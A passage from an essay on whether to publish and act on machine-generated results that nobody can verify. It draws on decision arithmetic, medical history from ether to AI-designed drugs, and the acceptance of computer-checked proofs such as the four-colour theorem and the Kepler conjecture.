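The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA, warns that mathematics could go from a shortage of proofs to an overload. He also thinks that deciding which results matter, and how to present them, could leave mathematics stronger, so time spent reviewing is not all wasted. LANA has not yet settled the abc conjecture, but it has helped to train Lean users in Japan and to formalize parts of the surrounding geometry. That work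 will be useful whether or not Mochizuki is right.

Machine results can also change what people choose to work on. In 2025 a mathematician named van Doorn decided to finish his own projects while he was still better at mathematics than AI, because "I want them to be mine", Quanta Magazine (2026) reports. He then made progress without AI on a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1981. The prospect of competition motivated him, but competition can also make years of work look redundant. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI and shown it to other mathematicians. He was still writing it up when Alpöge announced his own proof, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

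Masullo at least learned within a day that the rival proof was correct. A researcher whose problem has an uncheckable machine solution is worse off. If she carries on, someone may eventually confirm the machine's answer, and she will have come second. If she gives up and the answer is wrong, the problem stays unsolved because nobody is working on it. It is hard to say how often this happens, since people seldom record projects they abandoned or never began.

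An unchecked result can also mislead people who never set out to use it. Woit warns readers not to believe what they might find about the abc conjecture in a journal of the European Mathematical Society. A biologist or programmer who looks up the conjecture will find a peer-reviewed proof but may not find the dispute about it.

Unchecked claims also spread through AI developers, who train new models on published text. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, expect AI-assisted papers to make up a growing share of that text. They cite an experiment by Shumailov and colleagues in which successive generations of models, trained on AI-generated writing, produced less varied output and lost the rarer cases. The experiment measured variety rather than truth, so it does not show that false theorems would spread this way. But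 a model can learn from an unchecked claim even if nobody has decided to rely on it, and a warning label on the original paper helps only if people who copy the text also copy the label.

### When it pays to act without checking

People often act on things they cannot verify. Grandmasters study moves from chess engines that, in Carter's account, often play too far beyond the human level for anyone to understand them fully. They trust the engines because the engines are plainly better than any person. Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness* describes a civilization of button-pressers "casting spells that they couldn't have written themselves". Most of those people could at least find an engineer who understands the devices they use, but no such expert exists for a result that nobody can follow.

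In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) imagine an oracle that gives a correct answer to any question, such as a vaccine against a new virus, but never explains it. They write that most people would use the answers, and should. But nobody could say why the vaccine works, or continue the research if the oracle were no longer there. Doctors already prescribe metformin without fully understanding how it works. The oracle is assumed to be always right, whereas anyone who uses a real machine-generated result has to allow for error.

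A simple rule takes account of error. Let *p* be the probability that the result is right. Someone who acts on it gains *G* if it is right and loses *L* if it is wrong, while someone who does nothing gains and loses nothing. The expected value of acting is

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

This is positive when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, or, after rearranging, when

*p* > *L*/(*L* + *G*).

Suppose an engineer is thinking of replacing a working program with a faster, machine-written one that she cannot follow. She will save one week if the new program is sound and lose nine weeks repairing the damage if it is faulty. With *G* = 1 and *L* = 9, she should switch only if she is more than 90% confident that the program is sound, since 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. Now suppose a chemist has a machine's unexplained theory about which compounds to try first. Following it will save him nine weeks if it is right and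 lose him one week if it is wrong. With *G* = 9 and *L* = 1, his threshold is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, so he should follow the theory if he thinks it has more than a 10% chance of being right. At even odds, he can expect to gain four weeks, while the engineer can expect to lose four.

Both would like to check first. Imagine a check that costs *c* and always gives the right answer. Someone who would otherwise act still gains *G* when the result is right, and now avoids losing *L* when it is wrong. The expected value goes from *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* to *pG* − *c*, so the check is worth buying only if

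*c* < (1 − *p*)*L*.

At even odds, the chemist should spend at most half a week on a check. If it would take a whole week, he does better to go ahead without it. An engineer who is 95% confident would also act, but her possible loss is so much larger that she should be willing to spend up to 0.45 weeks, or just over two working days, on a check.

If nobody can check a result, the chemist has to decide without a check, and his threshold for acting stays at 10%. The claim that people act only on what they can verify therefore fails even for careful people who reason well, if they would lose little by being wrong compared with what they stand to gain.

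The same rule helps explain why mathematicians didn't use Mochizuki's proof. Someone who builds on a false theorem can lose years of work, while waiting does little harm, because a mathematician can prove that a statement holds *if* the abc conjecture is true and leave the conjecture for later. Mathematicians did this with the Riemann hypothesis for generations, and many of their proofs assume it. Few other professions have this option; a doctor, for example, can't give a patient a drug and leave the question of whether it works for later.

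The calculation also assumes that whoever acts bears the whole loss. Suppose the engineer loses only one of the nine weeks a faulty program would waste, and her customers lose the other eight. Her threshold for switching falls from 90% to 50%. At 60% confidence she expects to gain a fifth of a week, so she switches, but she and her customers together expect to lose three weeks.

People also overestimate *p*. Breakthrough Journal's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* describes drivers who followed early satellite navigation into lakes because they assumed it must be right, even when the route plainly made no sense. Such mistakes are more likely when a machine is usually right, since its users get out of the habit of checking. Companies already release software they have not fully checked. AI can write thousands of lines of code in minutes, more than reviewers can audit, and Murray reports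 in an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management that the code often "ships anyway".

### Too opaque to misuse, too opaque to use

Suppose, however, that people really did act only on what they could verify. Nobody would then use a drug formula that could not be checked, so releasing it would be safe but pointless. The laboratory would still have to count the hours other people spent trying to read the formula, so on balance the argument would favour keeping the result private.

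Benefit and harm don't always require the same degree of certainty. Hospitals and regulators wait for evidence because they are responsible for any harm they cause. Someone who doesn't care about hurting others, or intends to, ignores that harm and will act at a lower *p*. The people most likely to misuse an uncheckable result could therefore act on it while those most likely to do good with it were still waiting. However, a mathematician may benefit from a proof she cannot verify as a whole by using one of its techniques in a short proof that she can check. She doesn't have to rely on the original result, though she has to understand at least part of it.

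A supporter of release can reply that the result may become checkable later, as has happened quickly in mathematics. On 4 September 2026 Anthropic announced that a prototype of Claude had formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, work that might have taken people ten years, according to Superinteressante's *Como o Claude Code formalizou o Último Teorema de Fermat*. Researchers can also come to understand a result quickly. Within weeks of OpenAI's October release, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had condensed the argument for its result on the Riemann zeta function to half a page, as Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports. He could not have done this if OpenAI had withheld the manuscript.

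This is a good reason to publish mathematics, but it undermines the harmlessness argument. If readers will one day be able to verify a result and use it well, they will also be able to use it badly, and by then the laboratory can't recall the copies. Before releasing a result, a laboratory therefore has to ask how much damage someone who understood it could do. The answer is usually very little for a theorem about prime numbers, but it may be a great deal for a hazardous design, even if nobody can make sense of the design today.

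The laboratory could instead hold the result until its own tools can read it. It would then know more about the danger before deciding whether to publish. But it would lose the help of outsiders, who may be better at finding mistakes. Scholze and Stix could examine Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture because he had posted it. How long to wait therefore depends mainly on how harmful the worst use could be, and hardly at all on how difficult the text is to read.

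### When software acts on the result

The harmlessness argument concerns what people do, but programs called agents can now use an AI model to choose actions and carry them out. Bisht and colleagues found that a minority of the systems that developers call AI scientists already operate laboratory equipment. Such a system could follow a published recipe and mix chemicals without anyone having judged whether the recipe is sound.

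People may check a system's output at first and then stop. Willison quotes the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who warns that more and more systems take consequential actions based on untrusted model output. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, and companies gradually skip human oversight because "it worked last time". Willison compares this to the organizational failures that people partly blame for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

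Agents can also repeat a mistake on a large scale. Suppose a thousand agents each adopt a different unverified program, with a gain of 1 if it is sound, a loss of 9 if it is faulty and a 99% chance that it is sound. About ten of the programs will be faulty, and the gains will easily exceed the losses. Now suppose that all thousand agents adopt the same program. The expected total gain is 900 in both cases, but now there is a 1% chance that every agent fails at once, with a total loss of 9,000. A popular result that nobody has checked creates the second kind of risk, even though each agent's choice looks just as reasonable as in the first case.

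A result too opaque for people to use might still do good or harm, because AI agents may be able to use it. In January 2026 a social media platform called Moltbook opened for AI agents only. Carter reports that users registered more than 2.5 million agents and that some stopped writing in English. He admits that their output was closer to slop than to science, but he expects that agents working together on research problems could produce science that people cannot read.

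Heidari and Mohseni value understanding partly because it lets a community anticipate, diagnose and correct failures. If an agent acted on a result that nobody understood and something went wrong, the people repairing the damage might not know where to start. Asking a person to approve each action would not help much if that person could not judge the result either. The agent's owner can still restrict what it does, for example by limiting which chemicals it may order, without knowing whether the result is right.

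## How medicine adopted treatments without knowing how they work

Doctors have often used treatments that nobody could explain, including metformin. Several writers on medical AI treat these drugs as a precedent. They argue that if a surgeon can operate on a patient under a gas without knowing how it works, a researcher can use a machine's answer without an explanation. Whether the comparison holds depends on what doctors had in place of an explanation.

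### Anaesthesia, aspirin and lithium

On 16 October 1846 the dentist William Morton gave ether to a patient at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, and the man lay still while a surgeon cut a tumour from his neck. The audience needed no theory to see that the ether had worked, and surgeons in London were using it by December. Horace Wells had tried a similar demonstration with nitrous oxide in 1845, but it failed, mainly because the gas is too weak to use alone, according to *Molecular and Integrative Physiological Effects of Isoflurane Anesthesia*.

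An explanation took much longer. Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton noticed that the anaesthetics that dissolve best in fat are also the strongest, which suggested that they work by dissolving in the fatty parts of brain cells. This theory dominated for decades. According to *Are volatile anesthetics neuroprotective or neurotoxic?*, the strength of an anaesthetic gas rises linearly with its solubility in olive oil. But the theory does not explain why the mirror-image forms of some anaesthetics differ in strength when they dissolve equally well in fat, or why some compounds very similar to anaesthetics hardly anaesthetize at all.

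Most researchers now think that anaesthetics act on proteins in nerve cells. Garcia, Kolesky and Jenkins (2010), in *General Anesthetic Actions on GABAA Receptors*, identify one of the most important, a receptor that makes nerve cells less active. *Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics* says it is still unclear which of the known targets matter most. Researchers also disagree about where in the brain the drugs work. They long assumed that the drugs act throughout the brain, but *From molecule to oblivion* disputes this. The mistaken assumption did patients little harm, because anaesthetists adjusted the dose by watching the patient.

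A few successful demonstrations can show that a gas prevents pain, but they can't reveal a risk of one death in several thousand. Doctors took up chloroform in November 1847 on this kind of evidence, and in January 1848 a 15-year-old girl died under it during an operation on her toenail.

Chemists at the German company Bayer made pure aspirin in 1897. Doctors adopted it because they knew that related substances from willow bark worked and because patients reported less pain. In 1971 the pharmacologist John Vane showed that aspirin stops the body from making prostaglandins, chemicals that contribute to pain and fever. In 1995 other researchers published the structure of the enzyme that aspirin acts on, showing the drug's effect. The same enzyme helps blood to clot, which gave researchers a reason to expect that aspirin would help during a heart attack, but they still had to test the idea.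 In a trial of 17,187 patients published in 1988, a month of aspirin cut deaths from heart and circulatory causes over five weeks from 11.8% to 9.4%. Nobody has fully explained why aspirin is linked to Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness in children, but doctors avoid giving it to children because the statistical link is strong.

The Australian psychiatrist John Cade tried lithium on people with mania after it made guinea pigs sluggish, though he may simply have poisoned the animals. In 1949 he reported that all ten of his manic patients had improved. Stronger evidence came from a Danish trial published in 1970, in which researchers secretly switched some patients who were doing well on lithium to a placebo. More than half of them relapsed within five months, while nobody who stayed on lithium did. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved lithium for mania the same year.

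Lithium affects several enzymes in the brain, and researchers still don't know which of these effects steadies mood. A harmful dose is only slightly larger than a useful one, but doctors can control this danger without knowing how the drug works, by measuring the amount in the patient's blood.

### How a trial takes the place of an explanation

A randomized trial can test whether a drug works without anyone knowing what it does inside the body. If a doctor offers a new drug to anyone who asks for it, and those patients recover faster than the rest, the drug may have helped them, or they may have been younger or richer to begin with. In a randomized trial, chance decides who gets the drug. Chance has no connection with age, diet, genes or any undiscovered cause of illness, so in a large trial the two groups will be similar in all these respects. If many more people then recover in the group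 given the drug, the drug is the likely reason. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the drug and who is taking a placebo, which keeps their hopes from affecting the result.

A small trial can miss a useful drug or make a useless one look good, because chance has a larger effect on the results of small groups. If half the people in each group would recover without treatment, chance alone will often produce a gap in recovery rates of up to 14 percentage points between two groups of 100, compared with about 1.4 points between groups of 10,000.

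American law doesn't require a company to show how its drug works before selling it. Since 1962 the company has had to show "substantial evidence" that the drug is effective, from "adequate and well-controlled investigations". Since 1997 the FDA has been able to accept one such investigation together with confirmatory evidence. The company must also show that the drug is safe, which in practice means that its benefits justify its risks. A separate regulation requires the label to summarize the drug's mechanism or state that it is unknown. The label for modafinil, which keeps people awake, states that the mechanism is unknown. In the European Union, regulators must refuse a drug if the company has not adequately shown that it works or if its risks outweigh its benefits.

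Mechanisms do play a part in drug development and approval. Companies study a drug in cells and animals before they give it to people, and the FDA can grant early approval to some drugs for serious diseases if they improve a marker that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. For example, it may approve a cancer drug that shrinks tumours before anyone can tell whether patients live longer. Early approval relies on a theory about how the marker and the outcome are connected.

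### A good theory that killed patients

Heart attack survivors were more likely to die suddenly if their hearts often produced extra beats, so cardiologists in the 1980s theorized that suppressing those beats would save lives. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats, and cardiologists expected them to prevent deaths. The FDA had already approved both on evidence that they suppressed irregular rhythms.

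The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which the US government funded, began testing this in 1987. Its design favoured the theory, because the investigators first gave patients the drugs and then randomized only those whose extra beats had decreased. They assigned 755 patients to one of the two drugs and 743 to a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs died (8.3%), compared with 26 on the placebo (3.5%). The drugs were meant to prevent deaths from irregular heart rhythms, but 43 patients on the drugs died this way, compared with 16 on the placebo. The drugs caused roughly one extra death for every 21 people who took them, and the investigators stopped this part of the trial in April 1989.

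The cardiologists were right that extra beats predicted death and that the drugs suppressed those beats. But the drugs also changed how electrical signals travel through a damaged heart, which probably made fatal rhythms more likely. A doctor without a comparison group might never have noticed, because if one patient in twelve died within ten months of treatment, heart disease would have seemed the obvious cause.

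An AI system that proposes a drug can usually give a plausible explanation of why it should work. Given the results of CAST, such an explanation can justify running a trial but is a poor reason to use the drug without one.

### Semmelweis and the cost of waiting for a mechanism

The opposite mistake is to reject an effective treatment because nobody can explain how it works. In the 1840s the Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics, which admitted women on alternating days. Doctors and medical students staffed the first clinic, and midwives staffed the second. In 1846, 11.4% of the women who gave birth in the first clinic died (459 of 4,010), mostly of childbed fever, compared with 2.8% in the second (105 of 3,754).

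In 1847 a colleague of Ignaz Semmelweis, a Hungarian doctor in the first clinic, died of a similar illness after a student's scalpel cut him during an autopsy. Semmelweis concluded that students were carrying something from the corpses to the women. From May he made the students wash their hands in a solution of chlorinated lime. In 1848 the first clinic lost 45 of 3,556 women (1.3%), about the same proportion as the midwives' clinic. At the 1846 rate, about 360 more of them would have died.

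Many leading physicians rejected Semmelweis's conclusion. They thought that childbed fever had many causes, including bad air, and he couldn't say what the invisible particles on the students' hands were or how such a small amount could kill. He also weakened his case by not publishing a full account until 1861 and by insulting his opponents. He had no randomized trial, although assigning women to clinics by the day of admission is a fairly good substitute. He left the hospital in 1849, and doctors in much of Europe didn't disinfect their hands routinely until after Louis Pasteur and Joseph Lister had made the case for germs in the 1860s.

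Semmelweis's critics could have tested handwashing without accepting his theory. A sceptical head of another clinic could have put out basins of chlorinated lime for six months and counted the deaths. If Semmelweis had been wrong, the clinic would have lost some time and its staff would have had sore hands, so even a small chance that he was right justified the trial.

### Drugs that AI systems proposed

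A drug that comes from an AI system may be unexplained because nobody knows what it does in the body, because nobody knows why the model chose it, or both. A trial can test the drug in any of these cases, and researchers have so far judged such drugs the same way they judge others.

An early example is halicin, an antibiotic that Jonathan Stokes, James Collins and their colleagues at MIT described in 2020. They trained a neural network on 2,335 molecules whose effect on the bacterium *E. coli* they had measured, and used it to rank about 6,000 other compounds, mostly existing or experimental drugs. They tested the 99 most promising in the laboratory, and 51 stopped the bacteria from growing, compared with only two of the 63 ranked lowest. Halicin, which other scientists had once studied as a treatment for diabetes, also cleared infections in mice. The team first established that halicin kills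 bacteria and then investigated how. They found signs that it disrupts the electrical and chemical gradient across the cell membrane that bacteria use for energy.

Rentosertib has gone further. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. The company used one AI system to identify a protein called TNIK as a target and a second to design a molecule to block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that a trial in 78 healthy volunteers found no serious obstacle to testing the drug in patients. Rentosertib had a proposed mechanism before any patient took it, but nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before the company's work. In *AI Meets IPF*, Insilico Medicine concedes that none of its advances matter unless the drugs prove safe and effective in trials.

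The company published its first trial in patients in June 2025. Researchers at 22 sites in China randomly assigned 71 people to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, and neither the patients nor the doctors knew who was taking which. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* gives the number of patients in each group who had side effects or other medical problems during the trial:

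| Treatment | Patients | Any adverse event | Serious adverse event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 17 | 12 | 3 |
| 30 mg once a day | 18 | 13 | 2 |
| 30 mg twice a day | 18 | 15 | 4 |
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | 15 | 7 |

The main measure of benefit was forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the group taking 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 ml in the placebo group. This is encouraging because existing drugs only slow the decline. But the groups were very small, so the averages are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true average, ran from 10.9 to 185.9 ml for the drug and from −116.1 to 75.6 ml for the placebo. A rough calculation from these ranges puts the drug's advantage between −10 and 250 ml, so it may have no advantage. The company calls the rate of serious adverse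 events low, but seven of the 18 patients on the most promising dose had one. The groups were also too small to show whether the drug caused these events.

A larger trial should settle the matter. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) describes a plan to enrol 320 patients and treat them for 52 weeks. The first patient took the drug in September, and the lead investigator expected approval to take another three to four years if all goes well (Insilico Medicine, 2026). By comparison, the company's AI-assisted search for the molecule took about 18 months.

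Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, is closer to the market. Psoriasis causes scaly patches on the skin. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* describes the drug as designed with AI. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) reports that in two large trials, 61.3% and 51.9% of patients taking it had at least a 90% improvement after 16 weeks, compared with 5% and 4% on a placebo. Takeda, which owns the drug, announced that the FDA had accepted its application and would aim to decide in the first quarter of 2027. The drug blocks a protein that another company's psoriasis pill already targets, so how it works is fairly well understood. It still shows that regulators don't need a special procedure for a molecule just because a computer helped design it.

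### London's defence of accuracy

The philosopher Alex London has used medicine's history to defend AI systems that diagnose patients or predict their outcomes but can't explain their answers. Critics of these systems expect a medical expert to reason like a structural engineer, who can say why a bridge will stand. London replies that engineers know most of the relevant causes, but medical knowledge of causes has many gaps, so a careful trial is often more reliable than the theory behind it.

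London also argues that the demand for explanations has harmed patients. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies, removing as much tissue as they could, on the theory that this would keep breast cancer from returning. Trials later showed that less drastic operations worked as well. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which researchers expected to protect them. More of them developed cancer and died than in the placebo group. London adds that an experienced doctor's judgement is also hard to inspect, and that testing a program's accuracy is easier. He concludes that a general preference for simpler but less accurate systems would lead to more deaths.

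Researchers trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it rated people with asthma as low-risk. Asthma patients in the data did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The network was accurate about patients who received the usual treatment, but a hospital that used it to decide who needed intensive care would have sent home some of the people in most danger. London's argument therefore supports using a system only for the task it was tested on.

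Doctors also have to be willing to use the system. Suppose doctors are right 80% of the time without help, and an unexplained system is right 95% of the time. If they follow it in a random half of their cases, they will be right 87.5% of the time. They would do slightly better with a system that is right 90% of the time and that they always follow because they understand it. London's comparison of accuracy leaves out this argument for explanations, although doctors could also learn to trust the more accurate system by seeing its results.

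### Zittrain's intellectual debt

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, accepts that it would be absurd to refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knows how it works, but he worries about what happens as such unexplained answers accumulate. He uses the term "intellectual debt" for benefiting from an answer now and leaving the explanation for later. In medicine, it took about a century to explain how aspirin works. Zittrain thinks machine learning lets every field accumulate unexplained answers in this way, and much faster.

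Unexplained answers may interact in dangerous ways that nobody foresaw. Ten drugs make 45 possible pairs and a hundred make 4,950, not counting combinations of three or more. Companies can't run a trial of every combination, so doctors discover many bad interactions only after people have taken the drugs together. Knowing how a drug works helps narrow the search. Ibuprofen, for instance, blocks the site on an enzyme where aspirin acts, so a person who takes ibuprofen first may lose aspirin's protection against clots. Researchers who know this can test that pair before thousands of others.

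Zittrain's clearest example comes from bookselling rather than medicine. In 2011, two Amazon booksellers priced the same biology book automatically. One set its price at 99.83% of the other's, and the second set its price at 127.059% of the first's. Each rule made sense alone, but together they raised the price by about 27% a day, until the cheapest copy cost more than $1.7 million. At that rate, a $100 book would reach that price in about six weeks. Testing either rule against a seller with a fixed price would not have revealed the problem.

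London and Zittrain can both be right, because London mostly compares one system with the alternatives and Zittrain is concerned with thousands of systems at once. A trial of one drug supports using it in similar patients, but it provides little evidence about what will happen when a hospital adds ten more unexplained tools. Zittrain wants people to keep a public record of where they rely on unexplained answers, rather than ban them, so that researchers know which ones most need explaining. Such a record would cost little compared with a trial, and it would be most useful for answers that other systems build on.

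### Whether a trial is enough to establish a cause

The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that establishing a cause in medicine normally requires evidence that the treatment makes a difference to the outcome and evidence that some mechanism connects the two. Other philosophers now call this claim the Russo–Williamson thesis. It would explain why Semmelweis's figures failed to persuade his colleagues and why a theory without a trial was not enough in CAST.

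One experiment supports considering whether a treatment could plausibly work when judging evidence that it does. In 2001 the Israeli physician Leonard Leibovici reported that he had randomly divided 3,393 patients with bloodstream infections into two groups and had someone pray for one group. The patients' hospital stays had taken place four to ten years before the prayer. Those in the prayer group had left hospital sooner, by a margin that chance would rarely produce. Almost nobody concludes that prayer can shorten a hospital stay that is already over, because there is no believable way for it to do so.

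A calculation shows why this response is reasonable. Suppose trials detect 80% of treatments that work and give false positives for 5% of those that don't. If half of the treatments tested work, 1,000 trials will produce 400 correct positive results and 25 false ones, so a positive result is 94% likely to be right. Now suppose the treatments are so implausible that only one in 1,000 works. Then 10,000 trials will produce eight correct positive results and about 500 false ones, so a positive result is less than 2% likely to be right. A believable mechanism makes a positive result more convincing because it raises the probability, before the trial is run, that the treatment works.

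Anaesthesia and lithium look like counterexamples to the thesis, since doctors accepted both without knowing how they worked. Its defenders can answer that people need evidence that a mechanism exists, not a description of it. Patients who breathed ether lost consciousness within minutes and woke when it wore off, which left little doubt that the gas was acting on them. A large, careful trial can provide the same kind of evidence by making chance and bias unlikely explanations for the result. This answer preserves the thesis but weakens its requirement so much that nearly every approved drug would meet it.

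The starting probability that a machine's unexplained proposal is right has to be based on something other than a mechanism. In the halicin study, it could be based on the laboratory tests, in which about half of the highly ranked molecules worked. With a starting probability that high, one good trial of a proposal would be fairly convincing even if nobody knew why the model had made it.

### How far the precedent reaches

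Nobody could explain how ether, aspirin and lithium worked, but people could find out whether they did. A surgeon could see within minutes whether a patient felt pain, and a psychiatrist could count relapses over five months. If nobody had been able to tell whether patients on lithium improved, using it would have been indefensible, however confident Cade was. David Sutherland, a physicist at the University of Glasgow, took a similar view of AI in his own field, telling Malone that reproducible results matter more than interpretable ones.

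The famous successes also make unexplained treatments look better than they are. London notes that about nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and that half of those that reach the last stage of trials fail there. Most of those drugs had a theory behind them and encouraging early results. Modern medicine owes a great deal of its success to discarding candidates, which a laboratory overlooks when it cites aspirin as a reason to trust its model's untested drug.

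The precedent supports giving an unexplained drug formula to researchers, provided that the formula isn't dangerous in itself. Publication lets them test it, and regulators still decide whether patients can receive it. The MIT team could tell other scientists about halicin without giving it to patients. The same reasoning applies to a new battery material, which engineers can make and charge a thousand times without knowing why it lasts. Withholding such results would prevent other researchers from checking whether they are right.

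The medical precedent does not support a result that has no outcome test, such as the theory of ageing that no experiment could settle. Nobody could test that theory as the Danish researchers tested lithium. Its supporters would need another reason to believe it, and the harmlessness argument, even if sound, would show only that publishing the theory does no damage.

Many results lie between these cases, because a test exists but is slow or expensive. The next rentosertib trial needs 320 patients for a year each. Trials of that size for a thousand similar drugs would need 320,000 patients, many with rare diseases. A laboratory that releases a list of such drugs can reasonably call them testable, but most may stay untested for decades.

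The medical model suits pure mathematics poorly because no number of successful trials can prove a formula about all whole numbers. The formula could hold for a billion examples and fail on the next. If there is a proof, a computer may be able to check it.

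## How mathematics came to accept proofs checked by computer

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved the four-colour theorem with a computer and told their colleagues that nobody could check the proof without one. Mathematicians argued for years about whether to accept it. A simpler computer proof largely ended the argument in 1997. In 2005 a proof assistant, the kind of program that now checks proofs written by AI systems, verified the whole theorem.

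### The four-colour theorem

The four colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a border never have the same colour. Francis Guthrie noticed this in 1852 while colouring the counties of England. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and Percy Heawood found the mistake in it 11 years later.

Appel and Haken kept Kempe's plan. If some maps need five colours, one of them has the fewest countries, and four colours are enough for any smaller map. If this smallest map contained a country with three neighbours, we could merge that country with a neighbour, colour the smaller map with four colours and put the country back. Its neighbours would use at most three colours, leaving one free for it. The map would then need only four colours, so it can't contain such a country. Mathematicians call an arrangement of countries "reducible" if they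 can rule it out in this way. If every map must contain at least one arrangement from a finite list, and every arrangement on the list is reducible, the theorem is true.

Kempe's list consisted of countries with two, three, four or five neighbours. It is enough to consider maps where no more than three countries meet at a point. Draw a dot for each country and a line between each pair of neighbours, so that the lines form triangles. For *V* dots, *E* lines and *F* triangles, Euler's formula gives *V* − *E* + *F* = 2. Each triangle has three sides and each line borders two triangles, so 3*F* = 2*E*, and therefore *E* = 3*V* − 6. Since each line joins two countries, the average number of neighbours is

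2*E*/*V* = 6 − 12/*V*.

The average is below six, so at least one country has five neighbours or fewer.

Kempe's argument failed for countries with five neighbours. Appel and Haken replaced that case with 1,482 larger arrangements, which reduced a question about infinitely many maps to a finite list. To show that an arrangement is reducible, a program has to consider how the ring of countries around it could be coloured, and each extra country in the ring multiplies the computing time by about four. A ring of 14, the largest in the proof, therefore takes about 64 times as long as a ring of 11. Appel and Haken reported that the work took 1,200 hours on three computers.

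Appel and Haken estimated that a person could check the other part of the proof, which shows that every map contains one of the arrangements, in a couple of months. The journal's referees checked that part from the authors' notes and used a separate computer program to check the 1,482 reductions.

### Tymoczko's objection

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four color theorem meant changing the meaning of "proof". He thought a proof had to be surveyable, meaning that a person can read all of it and see that the conclusion follows. Nobody could survey the computer's reducibility calculations, so a mathematician who believed the theorem was relying on a computer's output, much as a physicist relies on an experiment.

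Other philosophers replied that ordinary proofs also depend on evidence of this kind. Someone who does a ten-page calculation trusts her memory of page one when she reaches page ten, and mathematicians often cite theorems whose proofs they have never read. Kempe's proof supports their view, because it was short, elegant and surveyable, yet its error went unnoticed for 11 years. However, a surveyable proof does help a reader see why the theorem is true, and a list of 1,482 successful reductions gives her very little of that understanding.

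As Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) recounts, computers of the time stored data on magnetic material woven by hand into a mesh of wires, and many mathematicians had the more practical worry that a surge of electricity could make the machine miss the one arrangement that mattered. Running the program again would probably catch such an error, but Gonthier points out in *Formal Proof* that it would not catch a programmer's mistake, the most common cause of computer error.

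### The shorter proof and Gonthier's formalization

In *The Four-Colour Theorem* (1997), Robertson, Sanders and colleagues published a simpler proof with 633 arrangements. They undertook it partly because the first proof had never been fully accepted. Their proof also needed a computer, but mathematicians accepted it immediately, according to Quanta Magazine. Computers had become more familiar by then, and the shorter list of arrangements made it easier for others to check the proof with their own programs.

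Georges Gonthier, a computer scientist then at Microsoft Research, wanted to remove the remaining dependence on the programmer. In 2000 he and a colleague used Coq, a proof assistant older than Lean, to prove that part of the 1997 code was correct. They then had to ask whether they had correctly described what the code was supposed to do. The only way to be sure was to formalize the whole theorem, which they finished in 2005.

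Formalizing the reductions, the computer-heavy part of the proof, took only a few months of part-time work, while the basic theory of maps took a few years. Mathematicians usually settle points in that theory by looking at a picture, which Coq cannot check. Gonthier found that spelling out every step also uncovered some new and rather elegant mathematics, so formalization can add to understanding as well as certainty.

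The shorter proof did not explain why four colours are enough. Thomas, who helped write it, said in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* in 1998 that nobody yet fully understood the result. In March 2026 Carsten Thomassen and five colleagues posted another computer proof, with a longer list of 8,202 arrangements. A computer can deal with many of these arrangements at once, which reduces the number of steps needed to colour a map of *n* countries from about *n*² to about *n* log *n*. For a million countries, that is roughly 20 million steps instead of a trillion, ignoring constant factors. Thomassen told Quanta Magazine that he would still like a proof without a computer.

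### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 the astronomer Johannes Kepler proposed that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than about 74% of space, the share filled by the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. In 1998 the American mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof, completed with his student Samuel Ferguson. Like the four-colour proof, it reduced an infinite question to a finite list, here about 5,000 arrangements of balls around a central one. Ruling out the alternatives required solving about 100,000 optimization problems by computer. Hales submitted some 300 pages of text and about three gigabytes of programs and data.

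*Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, gave the proof to 12 referees. In 2003, after about four years, they reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. They had found no serious error but had run out of energy to keep looking. The journal published a shortened version in 2005, and another journal published the full proof in 2006.

Hales wanted his proof to be more than 99% certain, so in 2003 he started the Flyspeck project to formalize it, which he expected to take about 20 person-years. The team finished on 10 August 2014, using the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle, and published an account with 22 authors in 2017. Checking one group of inequalities took about 5,000 hours of processor time.

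A dozen experts had failed to verify the proof in four years, and a larger team with better tools took 11 years to do it. Flyspeck showed that proof assistants could handle an argument too large for referees, but also that almost nobody had the time or people to use them this way. A mathematician with an ordinary 100-page paper was not going to spend years of her own and her colleagues' careers formalizing it.

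### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean file contains definitions, a statement and a proof. The reference manual for Lean gives this complete example:

```lean
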